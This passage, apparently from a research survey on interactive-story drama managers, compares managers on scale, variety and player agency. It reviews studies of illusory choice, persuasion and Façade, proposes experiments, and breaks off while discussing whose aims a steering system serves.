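| Version | Plot points | Manager actions, including doing nothing | Quests | Rooms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 10 | 33 | 3 | 25 |
| Medium | 14 | 47 | 5 | 64 |
| Large | 18 | 62 | 6 | 64 |

They estimated that moving from the small version to the large one would take hundreds of edits to the triggers. With the manager, the designer describes eight new plot points and 29 new actions in a few lines each. The entry for getting a sword, for instance, lists its quest, its location and the earlier discoveries that give the player a reason to want it. The entry for having a character hand over the sword also includes a manipulation rating of 0.9 out of 1. With either approach, someone still has to write the characters' lines.

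The third test measured variety, since a manager that gave every player the same excellent story would be of little use. In 50,000 simulated sessions, the tree that best matched the manager produced more than 6,000 different stories, while the simplest tree produced over 14,000 of lower quality. The manager had not reduced the game to a handful of plots, as the learned manager did in *Anchorhead*. But any change in the order of plot points counted as a different story, and much of the variety came from the simulated player's unpredictable moves.

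This is decent evidence that the method scales better than triggers written one at a time. It doesn't show how long either version takes to write, because no one timed designers writing them. A good designer might also use one general rule, such as "never reveal an item before its clue", to cover dozens of cases that a tree has to list separately.

Chen later expressed the idea as a formula:

leverage = (quality × variations × control) / effort

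"Variations" means how much sessions can differ, and "control" means how easily the designer can change the story without breaking it. Players normally rate quality, but the designer scored it in the comparison with triggers. If players can't tell the managed game from the unmanaged one, the simplest equivalent to the manager is no script at all, rather than a 35-rule script.

### Language models as players and judges

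A language model can play a suspicious detective or a bored teenager, pursue a goal, and object when the story gets in the way, so it tests a storyteller harder than a program that moves at random. But the researcher's prompt sets that goal, and the model doesn't get bored or annoyed as a person would. Its results can also differ from people's, as they did in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

Language-model judges are most reliable when they look for specific faults. *When Stories Evolve* (2026) requires a judge to name the earlier fact, the claim that conflicts with it, why both can't be true, and the missing event that would have explained the change. The majority verdict of three judges agreed with human labels 85.7% of the time on 120 stories. The labelers had not seen the judges' answers, which makes this a stricter test than asking experts whether they disagree with a verdict they have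 been shown. At that error rate, a gap of a few points between two managers could come from the judges making more mistakes about one than the other.

AI judges seem weaker on steering, which is the manager's job. *MedGame* (2026), on storytelling games for medical students, compared GPT-5.2's scores with people's on 50 cases for each of two tasks. For the written narratives, its scores had an average correlation of 0.81 with those of three medical experts. For story direction, or how well a system organises the unfolding story, the correlation with two experienced game developers was 0.61. Squaring these correlations shows that the judge's scores account for about two thirds of the variation in human scores for the writing and just over a third for the direction. The second figure is uncertain because it is based on only two developers.

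Good prose can also hide a poor interactive experience. *NARRA-Gym for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models using both language-model judges and human ratings. Some models that wrote fluent stories did badly on user experience or with users who resisted the story.

### A sound comparison

Researchers usually present each manager with its own story, so readers can't separate the quality of one from the quality of the other. *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* calls the lack of shared benchmarks the "No Yardstick" problem, and its platform runs different managers on the same record of the world. A test with people could build on that design:

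1. **Use the same story material throughout.** Every manager gets the same plot points, text, characters and actions, and the designer states the aim before anyone plays.
2. **Include two controls.** One group plays with no manager. Another gets the same mix of interventions as the managed group but without regard to who is playing, as in Thue's tests of PaSSAGE.
3. **Run simulated players first.** They can find dead ends and search faults cheaply, before people spend time on a broken system.
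4. **Assign people at random and don't tell them which version they have.** If each person plays more than once, the order should vary, because players may feel more influential the second time, as they did with *Façade*.
5. **Log everything the manager does.** The record should hold what the player tried, what happened, and each hint, block or forced event. Huang and colleagues also log interventions that keep a story moving, which lets researchers separate a model's own work from repairs by the surrounding software.
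6. **Measure agency in two ways.** From the log, researchers can replay each decision with a different action and count how often the story changes in a way that matters. They can then ask players how much influence they felt. A block that nobody notices lowers the first measure and may not affect the second.
7. **Ask the designer too.** The designer reads sessions without knowing which manager ran them and says which ones achieved the aim. This checks the formula against the person who wrote it.
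8. **Choose the main measure and the number of players in advance.** This prevents researchers from searching afterwards for a subgroup in which the manager happened to win.

The main difficulty is recruiting enough players. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two versions requires about 64 people per group, or 192 across the three groups. Detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation would require nearly 1,200 people in total, about twelve times as many as played *EMPath* in the test that Chen describes.

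## Whether a well-structured story costs the player agency

Researchers disagree about whether designers have to take agency away from players to give a story structure. Some argue that they do, because players don't choose the events the manager causes and can't prevent the scenes the designer requires. For example, if the wolf must swallow Little Red Riding Hood, the player can't be the hunter who shoots it in time.

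The other answer is that good structure makes choices meaningful. Shooting the wolf matters because the wolf was about to eat somebody, and because the people it threatened behave differently once it is dead. If events followed no pattern, the hunter could shoot anything without consequence. Mateas's account of agency fits this view, since it relies on the plot to give players reasons to act.

A better-structured story may reduce players' agency, in which case designers have to decide how much agency each improvement in structure is worth. Structure may instead support agency, so that a better-built story can give players more of both. Two recent studies, one with simulated players and one with students, seem to have conflicting results.

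### What managers allow

Clerc and colleagues tested managers on a version of *Little Red Riding Hood* in which the player is the hunter. The designer marked one key scene, in which the hunter kills the wolf while Red or her grandmother is still in its belly. If the player kills the wolf before it has eaten either of them, that scene never happens. The story is complete when the grandmother has her cake.

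Researchers compared three managers. The permissive one invents a new action whenever the player types something the designer didn't write. The scripted one accepts only the designer's actions and responds to anything else with an action of its own, usually triggering an event. The blocking one follows the same script but also checks where each action would lead, and refuses any that would leave the story stuck.

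GPT-5 mini, a small language model, played the hunter 100 times with each manager. Clerc and colleagues then calculated four indicators from the records, each between 0 and 1:

- Player agency is the share of the player's proposals that the manager carried out unchanged.
- Manager control is the share of steps in the story that were system events rather than player actions.
- Designer's intent is the share of key scenes the session reached.
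- Robustness is the share of sessions that reached an ending instead of getting stuck.

| Manager | Proposals accepted | Steps that were events | Key scene reached | Stories completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permissive | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Scripted | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Scripted, with blocking of dead ends | 0.19 | 0.83 | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |

Clerc and colleagues didn't measure the last two indicators for the blocking manager, because its rules force every session through the key scene and away from dead ends.

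More control over the story does not always reduce the player's agency. In the first two rows, the scripted manager completed more than twice as many stories as the permissive one but accepted less than a quarter as many proposals. The blocking manager exercised the most control by far, yet it accepted more proposals than the plain scripted manager. A designer choosing between those two would lose nothing on either agency or structure by picking the blocking manager.

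One reason is that the indicators for agency and control count different things. Under the scripted manager, 52% of steps were player actions, but the manager accepted only 11% of proposals. It must often have refused a proposal without putting an event in its place, and the control indicator misses those refusals. Under the blocking manager, 17% of steps were player actions and the manager accepted 19% of proposals, so most of its refusals probably did lead to events.

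The same group found a bigger exception in *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM*, which used the same story and a slightly broader set of indicators. The manager that lets the other characters act after the player scored highest on both control (0.52) and agency (0.68). The researchers had expected it to restrict the player, but the characters' actions added to the player's instead of replacing them. It scored only 0.04 on the designer's intent, since the characters strayed far from the designer's scenes. That score is harsh because any event the designer didn't write counts against the manager, even one that suits the story, but the result still shows that a manager can be very active without serving the designer.

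Repairing the story reduced player agency in this comparison. The manager completed 80% of stories when it repaired dead ends and 52% when it did not. Repairs lowered its agency score from 0.44 to 0.27, because the manager takes over from the player at dead ends.

Like the choices feature in *Anchorhead*, the acceptance rate gives trivial and decisive actions equal weight. A manager that accepts nine greetings and errands but refuses to let the hunter shoot the wolf early scores 0.9. Clerc and colleagues acknowledge that their indicator measures the player's freedom to act, not what the player's actions change or how the player feels.

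### What players and game masters report

Fisher and colleagues anonymously paired students in an undergraduate game development class to play a text game, one as the player and one as the game master, and asked them how they felt. The game master had a manager's powers, including controlling the other characters, choosing when the player could act, and deciding whether attacks and thefts succeeded. Partners could communicate only through their actions in the game. In the story, a bandit has stolen a magical crown just before the heir's coronation, and anyone who puts it on inside the palace becomes monarch.

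Students rated their agreement with two statements on a five-point scale, both during play and at the end. The first, about structure, was that every action in the story was important and well integrated. The second, about agency, was "I feel free to make meaningful choices that will influence this story". Twenty-five students agreed to share their data, and 30 of their sessions had ratings.

Ratings of structure and agency rose and fell together. The correlation between a person's final ratings of the two was 0.846 for players and 0.858 for game masters, where 1 would mean that the sessions ranked in the same order on both. Ratings given during play were about as strongly correlated.

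Partners' ratings, however, showed no clear link. The comparison closest to the narrative paradox, between the game master's rating of structure and the player's rating of agency, gave a correlation of only 0.055. This is evidence against a strong conflict between structure and agency, but it doesn't show that a game master's structure helps the player. With 30 sessions, a correlation has to be above roughly 0.3 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could easily have missed a weak link in either direction.

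Siler and Ware found the same pattern in an earlier pilot, *Structure, Agency, and Intent*, which analysed 22 sessions by 18 students in 2024. Their game was simpler, and the player's only stated goal was to bring a potion to a sick grandmother. Structure and agency correlated at 0.72 for players and 0.83 for game masters.

Siler and Ware also checked whether refusals made players feel less free. For each session, they calculated how often the game master made the player's attempts fail, as a share of the times it could have. Players who met more refusals tended to report more agency, with a correlation of 0.44, whereas a conflict between structure and agency would predict less. However, Siler and Ware ran so many tests that this correlation could be chance. The player's share of all actions in a session had almost no correlation with reported agency (0.06), but that share hardly varied between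 sessions.

The pilot's main result may be unreliable because students very often gave structure and agency the same number of stars, and Siler and Ware suspected that some were rating the story as a whole. The 2025 study replaced the stars with the two statements, but the correlation for players rose. Either the two feelings go together, or students were still answering both questions from one general impression. Some students also played more than once in the same role, so a few generous or harsh raters could have strengthened the correlation.

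### Making and accepting offers

Fisher and colleagues interpret their sessions through improvised theatre. Improvisers call anything an actor says or does on stage an offer, and a scene moves forward when the other actors accept an offer and build on it. In the game, every action is an offer. A player who tries to steal the guard's longsword offers a theft. If the game master makes the attempt fail, the guard has still caught someone trying to rob him, and the game master can build on that by having the guard arrest the player.

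On this account, a refusal need not reduce agency, because agency depends on whether the story takes up what the player did. The account also suggests why structure and agency might rise together. When partners build on each other's actions, the events connect, and each person can see what their actions led to.

Taking something from a player can give them a reason to act. In one session the alchemist stole and ate the player's food, and the game master then announced that the player's stomach was growling. The player took this as an attempt to make them hate the alchemist, and later had the alchemist locked in the stocks.

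Players' sense of agency fell at some point in 13 of the 29 sessions that reached an ending. In two of these, the game master seems to have ignored or undone the player's offers. Agency also tended to fall when the game master had the player arrested or made an action fail, but it often recovered quickly once the player had another way forward. Two players felt less agency after drinking an invisibility potion that they didn't know was poisoned, while two others ate poisoned food and felt no such drop. Fisher and colleagues attribute this difference to what players expected of each item.

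One player wanted to return the crown to the heir, but the alchemist stole a key the player had just bought. The player later killed the bandit, but the guard took the crown from the body first. The player then lost interest in the quest, killed all the other characters, collected every item and became monarch, but gave agency the lowest possible rating. In another session, a player who was allowed only one action, moving from one place to another, reported a positive sense of agency.

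Fisher and colleagues think the player who wanted to become monarch lost motivation after two setbacks because the game master hadn't given them a personal reason to fight the guard. They inferred this from logs and short written explanations, and another reader might blame the lost key alone.

How a manager refuses a player's action seems to matter in language-model games too. In *Narrative Adherence in LLM driven Games*, 12 people finished an adventure and then compared ways for the game master to turn down an action that didn't fit the plot. They preferred refusals that took the form of consequences in the story's world, and rated flat denial as the least appropriate. Unlike a flat denial, a consequence gives the player something new to respond to, which improvisers call an offer.

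### Why both results can hold

Clerc and colleagues measured what a manager permits, which can differ greatly from what people experience, as measured by Fisher and colleagues. The player who took the throne and the player who made one move illustrate this difference.

The two groups also mean different things by structure. For Clerc and colleagues, a well-structured session includes the scene the designer marked and reaches an ending, whereas the students judged whether the events they had seen belonged together. A player whose hunter kills the wolf early, saves everyone and delivers the cake might find the story very satisfying, although it misses the designer's key scene. A manager can therefore make the designer's scene more likely by refusing proposals, while players still feel freest in stories whose events belong together.

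Fisher and colleagues' correlation might also come from general enjoyment, because someone who is having a good time may agree with any positive statement about the game. The influence could also run from agency to structure, since a player pursuing a plan will probably see more connections between events.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that players can judge freedom separately from enjoyment. The study randomly assigned 130 people to a game in which they either typed freely to characters run by a language model or chose from preset lines. Typing freely increased players' sense of autonomy but lowered their trust in the system and made it harder to use, and their overall experience was not significantly better. However, Hsu and colleagues used several questions to measure autonomy, while the students in Kentucky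 answered only one question each about structure and agency, and a single question is easier to answer from a general impression.

### Changing the structure

Experiments in which researchers change a story's structure and then ask players about agency give better evidence than correlations. In *Multi-Agent Narrative Experience Management as Story Graph Pruning*, Ware, Garcia and colleagues (2019) tested the manager that deletes other characters' actions but never the player's. Twenty people played two versions of an adventure about buying medicine for a sick grandmother. In one, the manager had the other characters pursue their goals sensibly. In the other, their actions were largely random, although the researchers made sure players could always finish the game.

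Sixteen of the 20 players said that their actions had a more significant effect on the story in the orderly version, a split that is unlikely to occur by chance. Players had the same freedom to act in both versions, so this is the best evidence that ordering a story's events can increase players' sense of agency.

The experiment by Ware and colleagues doesn't settle the question for designers. Almost any story has more structure than random behaviour, and the order here came from the characters' motives rather than from scenes the designer required. Ware and colleagues also programmed the other characters to avoid actions that closed off endings, so the orderly version may have given players more influence as well as more order. Random behaviour was a stronger comparison than it sounds, because several players invented elaborate explanations for it and said they enjoyed the "plot twists".

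The evidence is less favourable when the structure is a designer's plot. In *Towards Self-Evolving Narrative Systems*, Sun, Shao and colleagues (2026) had 12 people play two language-model versions of an episode from the role-playing game *Divinity: Original Sin 2*. The structured version divided the story into scenes with key decisions and fixed conditions for ending each one. The other generated each scene in one go, without those conditions. On a five-point scale, the structured version scored 0.5 higher for coherence and 0.2 lower for agency. Four players complained that their choices led nowhere in the structured version, compared with one in the other. One player said that "no matter what I picked the story always returned to the same ending".

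A drop of 0.2 among 12 people could easily be chance, and the complaints are unreliable. When the same players later tried the same structured version as the baseline for another test, eight of them complained about their choices this time. In the first comparison, nine players also said that the structured version responded well to unusual input, compared with one for the unstructured version. Players could say anything in the unstructured version, and one persuaded a character that an enemy the player had just killed was only injured, so the killing no longer meant much.

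*CriticaLLM* (2026) tested a language-model game master designed to keep to its plot, and most players felt that their choices had only a slight impact. The researchers attribute this to a conflict between keeping the plot coherent and adapting it to the player. But most players also said that the game master often misunderstood what they were trying to do, which would make choices feel pointless in a loosely plotted story too.

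In *Symbolically Scaffolded Play*, Figueiredo and Elumeze (2025) had ten people play a detective game with both tightly and loosely instructed characters and found no reliable difference in the players' experience. In an evaluation with a language model as the judge, redesigned tight instructions made the character who runs the investigation more consistent but the suspects less believable. The right amount of structure may differ between characters in the same story.

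### An experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would have to vary how well events connect separately from whether the player can prevent a scene the designer wants. It could use four versions of the hunter story with the same characters and writing.

In two of the four versions, the other characters would pursue their goals and respond to earlier events. In the other two, the same events would occur in an arbitrary order. One version in each pair would let the hunter kill the wolf early and continue the story from there, and the other would always block the shot until the wolf had eaten someone. The researchers would ask about structure, agency and enjoyment separately.

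If structure reduces agency, players should report less agency whenever the story protects the designer's scene, however well its events connect. If structure makes choices meaningful, players should report more agency when the events connect, and the gain should be largest when the shot works. Both could be true, in which case designers should connect events carefully but require as few scenes as possible.

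A fifth version could test the enjoyment explanation by describing exactly the same events in better prose. If agency ratings rose, the question would be measuring enjoyment as well as influence.

Each change splits the players in half, so about 128 people across the four main versions would be enough to detect a half-standard-deviation effect of either change. Testing whether connected events help more when the shot works requires comparing two differences, which is a much noisier measurement. Detecting a gap of the same size between them would take about four times as many people, just over 500.

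## Whether it is enough that players feel in control

Suppose players reported just as much agency when the hunter's early shot always failed as when it worked. Some researchers treat agency as an experience, so blocking the shot would not reduce it if nobody noticed the constraint. Others treat agency as real influence over the story, so players who could never save Red had less of it, whatever they reported. Bennett, Roudaut and colleagues (2023), in *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, found a similar ambiguity in research on human–computer interaction, where "agency" and "autonomy" can mean anything from a sense of control to material independence.

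Many managers are built on the view that feeling in control is enough. The manipulativity feature in search-based managers penalises only the interventions that players are likely to notice. A manager that moves a spare key between places the player hasn't searched relies on the player never finding out.

### An illusion or a deception

Most people play a story once and see one route through it, so the routes they didn't take add nothing to their experience. Fiction also depends on hidden arrangements, and viewers don't feel cheated when the houses on a film set have no back walls. *Commitment to Meaning* (Tanenbaum and Tanenbaum, 2009) quotes the games columnist Anthony Burch, who defends the illusion of control on these grounds. In *Half-Life 2: Episode Two*, the player protects a base against huge alien machines, and the designers adjust the number of enemies and the strength of the player's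 allies so that the battle feels desperate but is very hard to lose. Burch admits this sounds dishonest but thinks it can be magical when it works.

On the other view, players enjoy the battle partly because they believe they saved the base, and that belief is mostly false. Someone who learns that a friend has been losing to them at chess on purpose usually thinks less of those victories, even though the games were fun at the time. The comparison with a film set also fails. Players pretend that the aliens are real, but they believe that the result depends on how well they fight, and they put in effort because of that belief.

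People's sense of control is also a poor guide to how much influence they have. Madary, in *The Illusion of Agency in Human–Computer Interaction*, argues that the sense of agency can arise when it shouldn't and fail to arise when it should. Experiments on interactive stories have found both.

### Choices that change only the next paragraph

Fendt, Harrison and colleagues, in *Achieving the Illusion of Agency*, tested in 2012 whether designers could save themselves the work of writing branches. Their players read a text adventure about Stump Junkman, a monster hunter looking for a king's stolen crown, and made six choices between two options. The story had three versions:

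- In the **branching** version, two of the six choices led to different events, and the text referred back to them later. A player who had searched the forest read about journeying back from it at the end.
- In the **linear version with feedback**, each option had its own paragraph, but the same event always followed. Players who chose the forest read about dense trees, those who chose the mountains read about a narrow path, and both found the way blocked.
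- In the **linear version with minimal feedback**, both options produced the same short reply. Whichever weapon players chose, they read "You grab your weapon and head out."

Of the 79 people who played the branching version, the researchers kept the 52 who took the route used for the linear versions. Another 54 people played the version with feedback, and 44 played the version with minimal feedback. After playing, everyone rated several statements on a five-point scale. The table gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two versions had the same effect. Values of 0.05 or less meet the usual standard for statistical significance.

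| Statement | Branching v. feedback | Branching v. minimal feedback | Feedback v. minimal feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| My actions were meaningful | 0.141 | 0.015 | 0.160 |
| My actions were important to the story's progress | 0.223 | 0.009 | 0.039 |
| I could see the results of my actions | 0.123 | 0.011 | 0.108 |
| Other choices would have made the story different | 0.030 | 0.003 | 0.153 |
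| I had control over the things I wanted to control | 0.084 | 0.032 | 0.254 |
| I would play again | 0.302 | 0.025 | 0.060 |

Fendt and colleagues concluded that feedback preserves most of the sense of agency, since the branching version did significantly better than the linear one with feedback on only one of the five agency statements. But with about 50 people per group, the test could easily miss a difference of less than half a standard deviation, and the test statistics favour the branching version on all five. They also favour feedback over minimal feedback, so the linear story with feedback probably gives a sense of agency between those of the other two versions. The groups also differed in gender balance, with women making up 32 of the 52 players in the branching group and 7 of the 54 in the feedback group.

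Each player saw only one route, so the branching group couldn't see that other routes existed. The main difference players could see was that the branching story later referred to their choice. If the difference in ratings is real, those references may explain it better than the branches do. A writer could add the same references to a linear story, but the experiment didn't include such a version.

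Players rated some choices higher than others in all three versions. Choosing between the forest and the mountains made them feel more influential than choosing between a sword and a crossbow, even where neither choice changed anything. Cardona-Rivera, Robertson and colleagues (2014), in *Foreseeing Meaningful Choices*, thought that players respond to the situations they expect each option to lead to. They described a situation by its place *S*, time *T*, the goal *G* of the player's character and the characters *C* involved:

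SV = ⟨*S*, *T*, *G*, *C*⟩

The function Δ(SV₁, SV₂) counts how many of the four components differ between two expected situations, so it ranges from 0 to 4. Players were predicted to feel more agency whenever Δ was above 0.

Nine judges compared the options in a new six-choice adventure. The choice between taking an ancient spellbook and taking a gun had a Δ of 0, while the choice between nursing a wounded guard and chasing the intruder who had hurt him had a Δ of 3. The 88 players rated each choice after finishing the game. For the three choices where Δ was above 0, the median answer was "agree" on every statement about agency, and players rated the other three the same or lower. This supports the prediction, but the researchers chose the exact ranking to test after seeing the ratings, so their statistical results look stronger than they are.

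They suggest that a manager could use this to decide when to intervene. If players feel little agency in choosing between a spellbook and a gun, overriding that choice takes little away from them. But a designer could also use the result to make a false choice convincing, by offering options that seem to lead to different places and then sending everyone to the same one.

### Persuading players to choose the designer's branch

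A manager can also leave every branch open and persuade the player to take the one the designer prefers. *Using Influence and Persuasion to Shape Player Experiences*, by Roberts, Furst and colleagues, reports a pilot study of this approach in an online choose-your-own-adventure story. They drew on methods that social psychologists have catalogued for getting people to agree to things. For example, people tend to return favours, so a villager who has just given the player bread is more likely to persuade them to go to a cave.

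Tanenbaum and Tanenbaum describe such an experiment by Roberts's group, in which adding carefully worded statements to the story led more players to take a particular action. In a questionnaire afterwards, players who had read the statements reported as much agency as those who had not, and they felt no more manipulated. *I want to slay that dragon* reports a small study that also influenced players' choices. Roberts's group later wrote programs that produced this kind of persuasion during play, with mixed success.

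The questionnaire results are good news if agency means feeling in control. But someone who thinks agency means having real influence will conclude only that the persuasion worked without players noticing, which is what they object to.

Persuasion seems easier to defend than a false choice, because the player can refuse and refusing has consequences. Characters in stories also try to influence one another, and a player who knows that a villager wants something can take that into account. Persuasion is harder to defend when it lies in the narrator's wording, because players don't expect the narrator to have a preference.

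### *Façade*: influence that players could not feel

In *Façade*, which Michael Mateas and Andrew Stern released in 2005, players influence the story but often can't tell. The player visits Grace and Trip, old friends whose marriage is failing, and can type anything to them. The story consists of short dramatic units called beats, such as an argument over drinks. Each beat has conditions that must hold before it can start, and it changes the level of tension. When a beat ends, software called the drama manager chooses the next one partly at random from the unused beats whose conditions hold, favouring those that keep the tension close to a curve the designers set.

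Mateas and Stern distinguish two kinds of agency. Players have local agency when characters react immediately and specifically to what the players have just done. They have global agency when their actions shape the whole story and its ending. The immediate feedback in Fendt's linear story imitates local agency without giving global agency.

Local agency in *Façade* depends on the program understanding the player. According to Mehta, Dow and colleagues in *Evaluating a Conversation-Centered Interactive Drama*, the program reduces whatever the player types to one or more of about 30 acts, such as agreeing, criticising or mentioning a topic, and then chooses a reaction. When it has no suitable reaction, a character says something like "Uh huh… Anyway…" and carries on. If the player raises a topic several times in a short period, the character who is sensitive about it gets annoyed.

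Mehta and colleagues had 12 people play three times each, then compared the program's logs with what players said while watching recordings of awkward moments. The program interpreted 73% of players' lines correctly and 9% wrongly, and gave no interpretation for another 7%. It assigned two opposite meanings to 3%, and typing problems caused errors in 5%.

Players often explained the program's mistakes away. One player mentioned Italy once, and when Trip complained that the player kept talking about it, the player decided that "something atrocious must have happened there". Others thought a character who ignored them was preoccupied or avoiding a painful subject. These players felt they were in a real conversation even when the program had not understood them.

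Players forgave silence more readily than a wrong answer. If the program found both a positive and a negative meaning in a line, it usually chose the negative one, because quarrels are more dramatic. One player tried to support Grace's decorating, but she took the remark the opposite way. Players generally strongly disliked such reversals. They also noticed when a character repeated a crude version of their words. A player who suggested talking in private didn't see why Grace replied as if she had been accused of being uncommunicative. Mehta and colleagues suggest that when the program finds opposite meanings, it should act as if it had understood nothing.

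Milam, Seif El-Nasr and Wakkary, in *A Study of Interactive Narrative from User's perspective*, got much more negative accounts from 11 game-design students who had never played *Façade*. Before playing, some expected a lot of freedom, and one said "I'm creating my own story". Afterwards, ten described a loss of control or of ownership of the story. Seven couldn't work out how their actions affected it. One compared typing to having a weapon without knowing how to use it.

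The two studies aren't directly comparable, since Mehta and colleagues asked about particular moments and Milam and colleagues asked about the whole experience. But both findings are consistent with players understanding individual replies without seeing how their own actions were changing the evening. The students also played only once, and in the replay study by Roth and colleagues, players of *Façade* felt more influential the second time.

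Psychologists have proposed that people judge their control over an outcome by whether they could foresee it, could bring it about, wanted it, and see a connection between it and their choice. Fendt and colleagues worked on the connection between choice and outcome. Thue and colleagues built their model of perceived agency around players' wishes, but the resulting system, PaSSAGE 2, gave no reliable benefit. The students in Milam's study mostly could neither predict what their words would do nor connect them with what happened.

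Questionnaires that ask only how much influence players felt can't separate these causes. *Naked and on Fire*, a 2021 paper on narrative games, instead took a phenomenological approach, which works from people's own accounts of an experience. The researchers believed theirs was the first such study of how players perceive agency in interactive stories, and hoped it would help others measure agency better.

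### Acting out a part

Tanenbaum and Tanenbaum reject the assumption that players mainly want freedom. They define agency as commitment to meaning, in which a player expresses an intention through an action and the game responds in keeping with that intention. The idea comes from speech act theory, which studies what people do by saying things. Someone who says "I will rescue the princess" makes a commitment, and others will judge them by whether they keep it.

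On this definition, a choice with large consequences can give a player no agency. In the science-fiction game *Mass Effect*, the player picks a short phrase and the hero, Commander Shepard, turns it into a longer line or an action. One player picked a phrase to mildly provoke a cult leader, and Shepard shot the man in the head. The choice changed the story a great deal, but Shepard's action wasn't what the player had intended.

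On the other hand, a player with no choice at all can have agency. Near the end of *Metal Gear Solid 4*, an ageing soldier, Snake, has to crawl through a tunnel full of microwave radiation. The player taps a button to keep him moving and is prompted to tap faster and faster. Burch points out that Snake can't die as long as the player presses the button every few seconds. Many players still wrote online that the scene had made them cry. Tanenbaum and Tanenbaum think each press commits the player to getting Snake through, so the player shares in telling the story even though its outcome is fixed.

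The evidence for this scene comes from fans who chose to post about it, with no comparison group. It also doesn't show whether players were moved because they had committed themselves to Snake's ordeal or because the prompts made them believe he would die if they slowed down. Only the second explanation requires deceiving players. An actor playing Hamlet knows the prince will die and can still play every scene wholeheartedly. If commitment explains the effect, players who know Snake can't die should still find the tunnel moving.

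Some designers also prefer a well-defined role to a wide choice of endings. In AdHoc Studio's *Dispatch* (2025), the player is Robert Robertson, a former superhero who sends reformed villains out on emergency calls. Its writers fixed the branches in advance, so it has no adaptive manager. In Creative Bloq's *A year on, how Dispatch makes player choices matter without '10,000 endings'* (2026), the studio's co-founder Nick Herman says developers wrongly assume that branching itself excites players. He puts a good story before branches, and he doubts that 10,000 endings would be as compelling as six or seven that the team had made as satisfying as it could. Robertson has a set personality, so the writers left out any option that would contradict it.

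The game also acknowledges past choices, as the branching story in Fendt's experiment did. According to the entertainment site Popverse, a character named Shroud appears near the end and recounts many of the player's earlier decisions, including whom they chose to romance.

Reviewers didn't accept every limit. Carter (2025), in *'Dispatch' Is Better at Superheroic Redemption Than Romance*, objected to being "forced into one of two pairings" that he wasn't sure he wanted, when he had come to save the day. On Tanenbaum and Tanenbaum's account, Robertson's fixed job is harmless because Carter had taken on that part, while the romance is intrusive because he hadn't taken on a lover's.

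Herman's view is a designer's judgment about one successful game rather than a test. An experiment by Iten is loosely consistent with it. In the first of four studies, being able to make choices in a simple game with a rich story did not make people appreciate it more.

### When players find out

None of the 150 people whose answers Fendt and colleagues compared learned during the experiment whether their choices had mattered, so their willingness to play again is weak evidence of what a second play would be like. Those who read the linear version with feedback were about as willing to play again as those who read the branching one. But if readers of the linear version had returned and chosen the mountains instead of the forest, they would have found the way blocked again, and after six such choices they would probably have realized that their choices didn't matter.

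Other studies give only anecdotes about what happens next, such as a complaint from a player in Sharma's study who recognised a blocked ending. *Façade* may improve on a second visit because players can discover that they really do influence the story. Players of a linear story with convincing feedback can discover only that they have no influence, so felt agency should fall, but these experiments didn't test this.

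Designers sometimes intend players to discover that their control is illusory. Stang argues in *Game Studies* that the agency players feel in video games is an illusion, and that this is a problem but also lets developers raise moral questions. *BioShock* tells a story about free will while denying players any meaningful control, so their lack of control becomes part of its subject. That defence doesn't apply when a designer hopes players never notice the illusion.

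### Telling players first

In *Computational techniques for reasoning about and shaping player experiences in interactive narratives*, Roberts (2010) describes players as "(often unknowing) participants" in creating the experience. The simplest way to deal with the charge of deception is to tell players before they start that the system will steer them.

Designers may fear that telling players the truth would ruin the effect. Knowing that Snake can't die might turn a desperate crawl into a chore, and a player who knows that the forest and the mountains lead to the same troll has no reason to think about which to take. Fendt and colleagues have a related worry about their own experiment, because they called the story a choose-your-own-adventure and players probably assumed from the label that their choices mattered. They suggest running the study without the label, which would remove a misleading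 cue but still not tell players the truth.

A specific warning probably spoils more than a general one. If players are told "Some scenes will happen whatever you do," they are still uncertain at each choice, much as a magician's audience knows there is a trick but not where. "This choice changes nothing" removes that uncertainty just when the player needs it. A general warning also lets players decline or approach the story as an actor would, so it answers most of the objection about consent while giving away little of the plot. It wouldn't excuse a designer who then told players that a particular choice would change the ending when it wouldn't.

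The studies described here didn't test any of these warnings, but Fendt's design could do so with only small changes. Researchers could give half the players of each version a general warning, ask everyone the same questions, and then let them play again. If the warning lowers agency ratings for the linear story but not the branching one, the linear story's ratings depended on a false belief. If it lowers neither, designers have little reason to keep the steering secret.

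Publishers currently tend to advertise that players' choices have real effects. *Dispatch Season 2 Is Happening With Aaron Paul Returning In Lead Role* (Stewart, 2026) reported the sequel on 4 December, and its headline added that choices from the first season would matter. Players who kept different saved games will be able to check whether they do.

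## Whose aims a storyteller may serve

Players who know that a storyteller will steer them still don't know what it is steering them towards. A storyteller can serve four kinds of aim. The first is a good story, as when Weyhrauch's manager raised the designer's score. The second is the player's enjoyment, as when Yu and Riedl's recommender followed readers' ratings. The third is a purpose the player has accepted, such as learning microbiology or practising how to calm a crowd. The fourth is something that the operator (whoever runs the storyteller for its users) wants and the player may not, such as a longer session, a purchase or a change of political opinion.

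These aims often coincide. People play longer when a story is good, and an operator who sells good stories makes money by pleasing players. A museum that spreads out its visitors to prevent crowding pursues its own aim, but most visitors would agree with it if asked. The aims conflict when the manager has to choose between what is best for the player and what is best for the operator.

### One method, any objective

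The search that Nelson and Mateas described works backwards from the value of each finished session. Someone has to supply the function for this value, and the rest of the search runs the same way whatever that function measures. Learning methods are just as flexible, because the reward can be a test score, a rating or minutes played.

Suppose a student in a medical mystery is stuck on a clue, and the manager can take one of four actions. The table gives invented predictions of how the session would turn out after each.

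| Manager action | Designer's story score (0 to 1) | Student's rating (1 to 5) | Learning gain | Minutes played |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rival solves the clue first | 0.9 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 25 |
| The doctor explains the clue | 0.6 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 20 |
| The doctor asks a leading question | 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 30 |
| A villager sends the student on an errand | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 50 |

Each manager picks the action that scores highest on a single measure. One that maximises the story score lets the rival win, one that follows ratings has the doctor explain, one trained on learning asks the leading question, and one trained on session length sends the student on the errand.

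An operator doesn't have to abandon the player's enjoyment to change the outcome. Suppose the manager mixes ratings and minutes, with a weight *w* on minutes:

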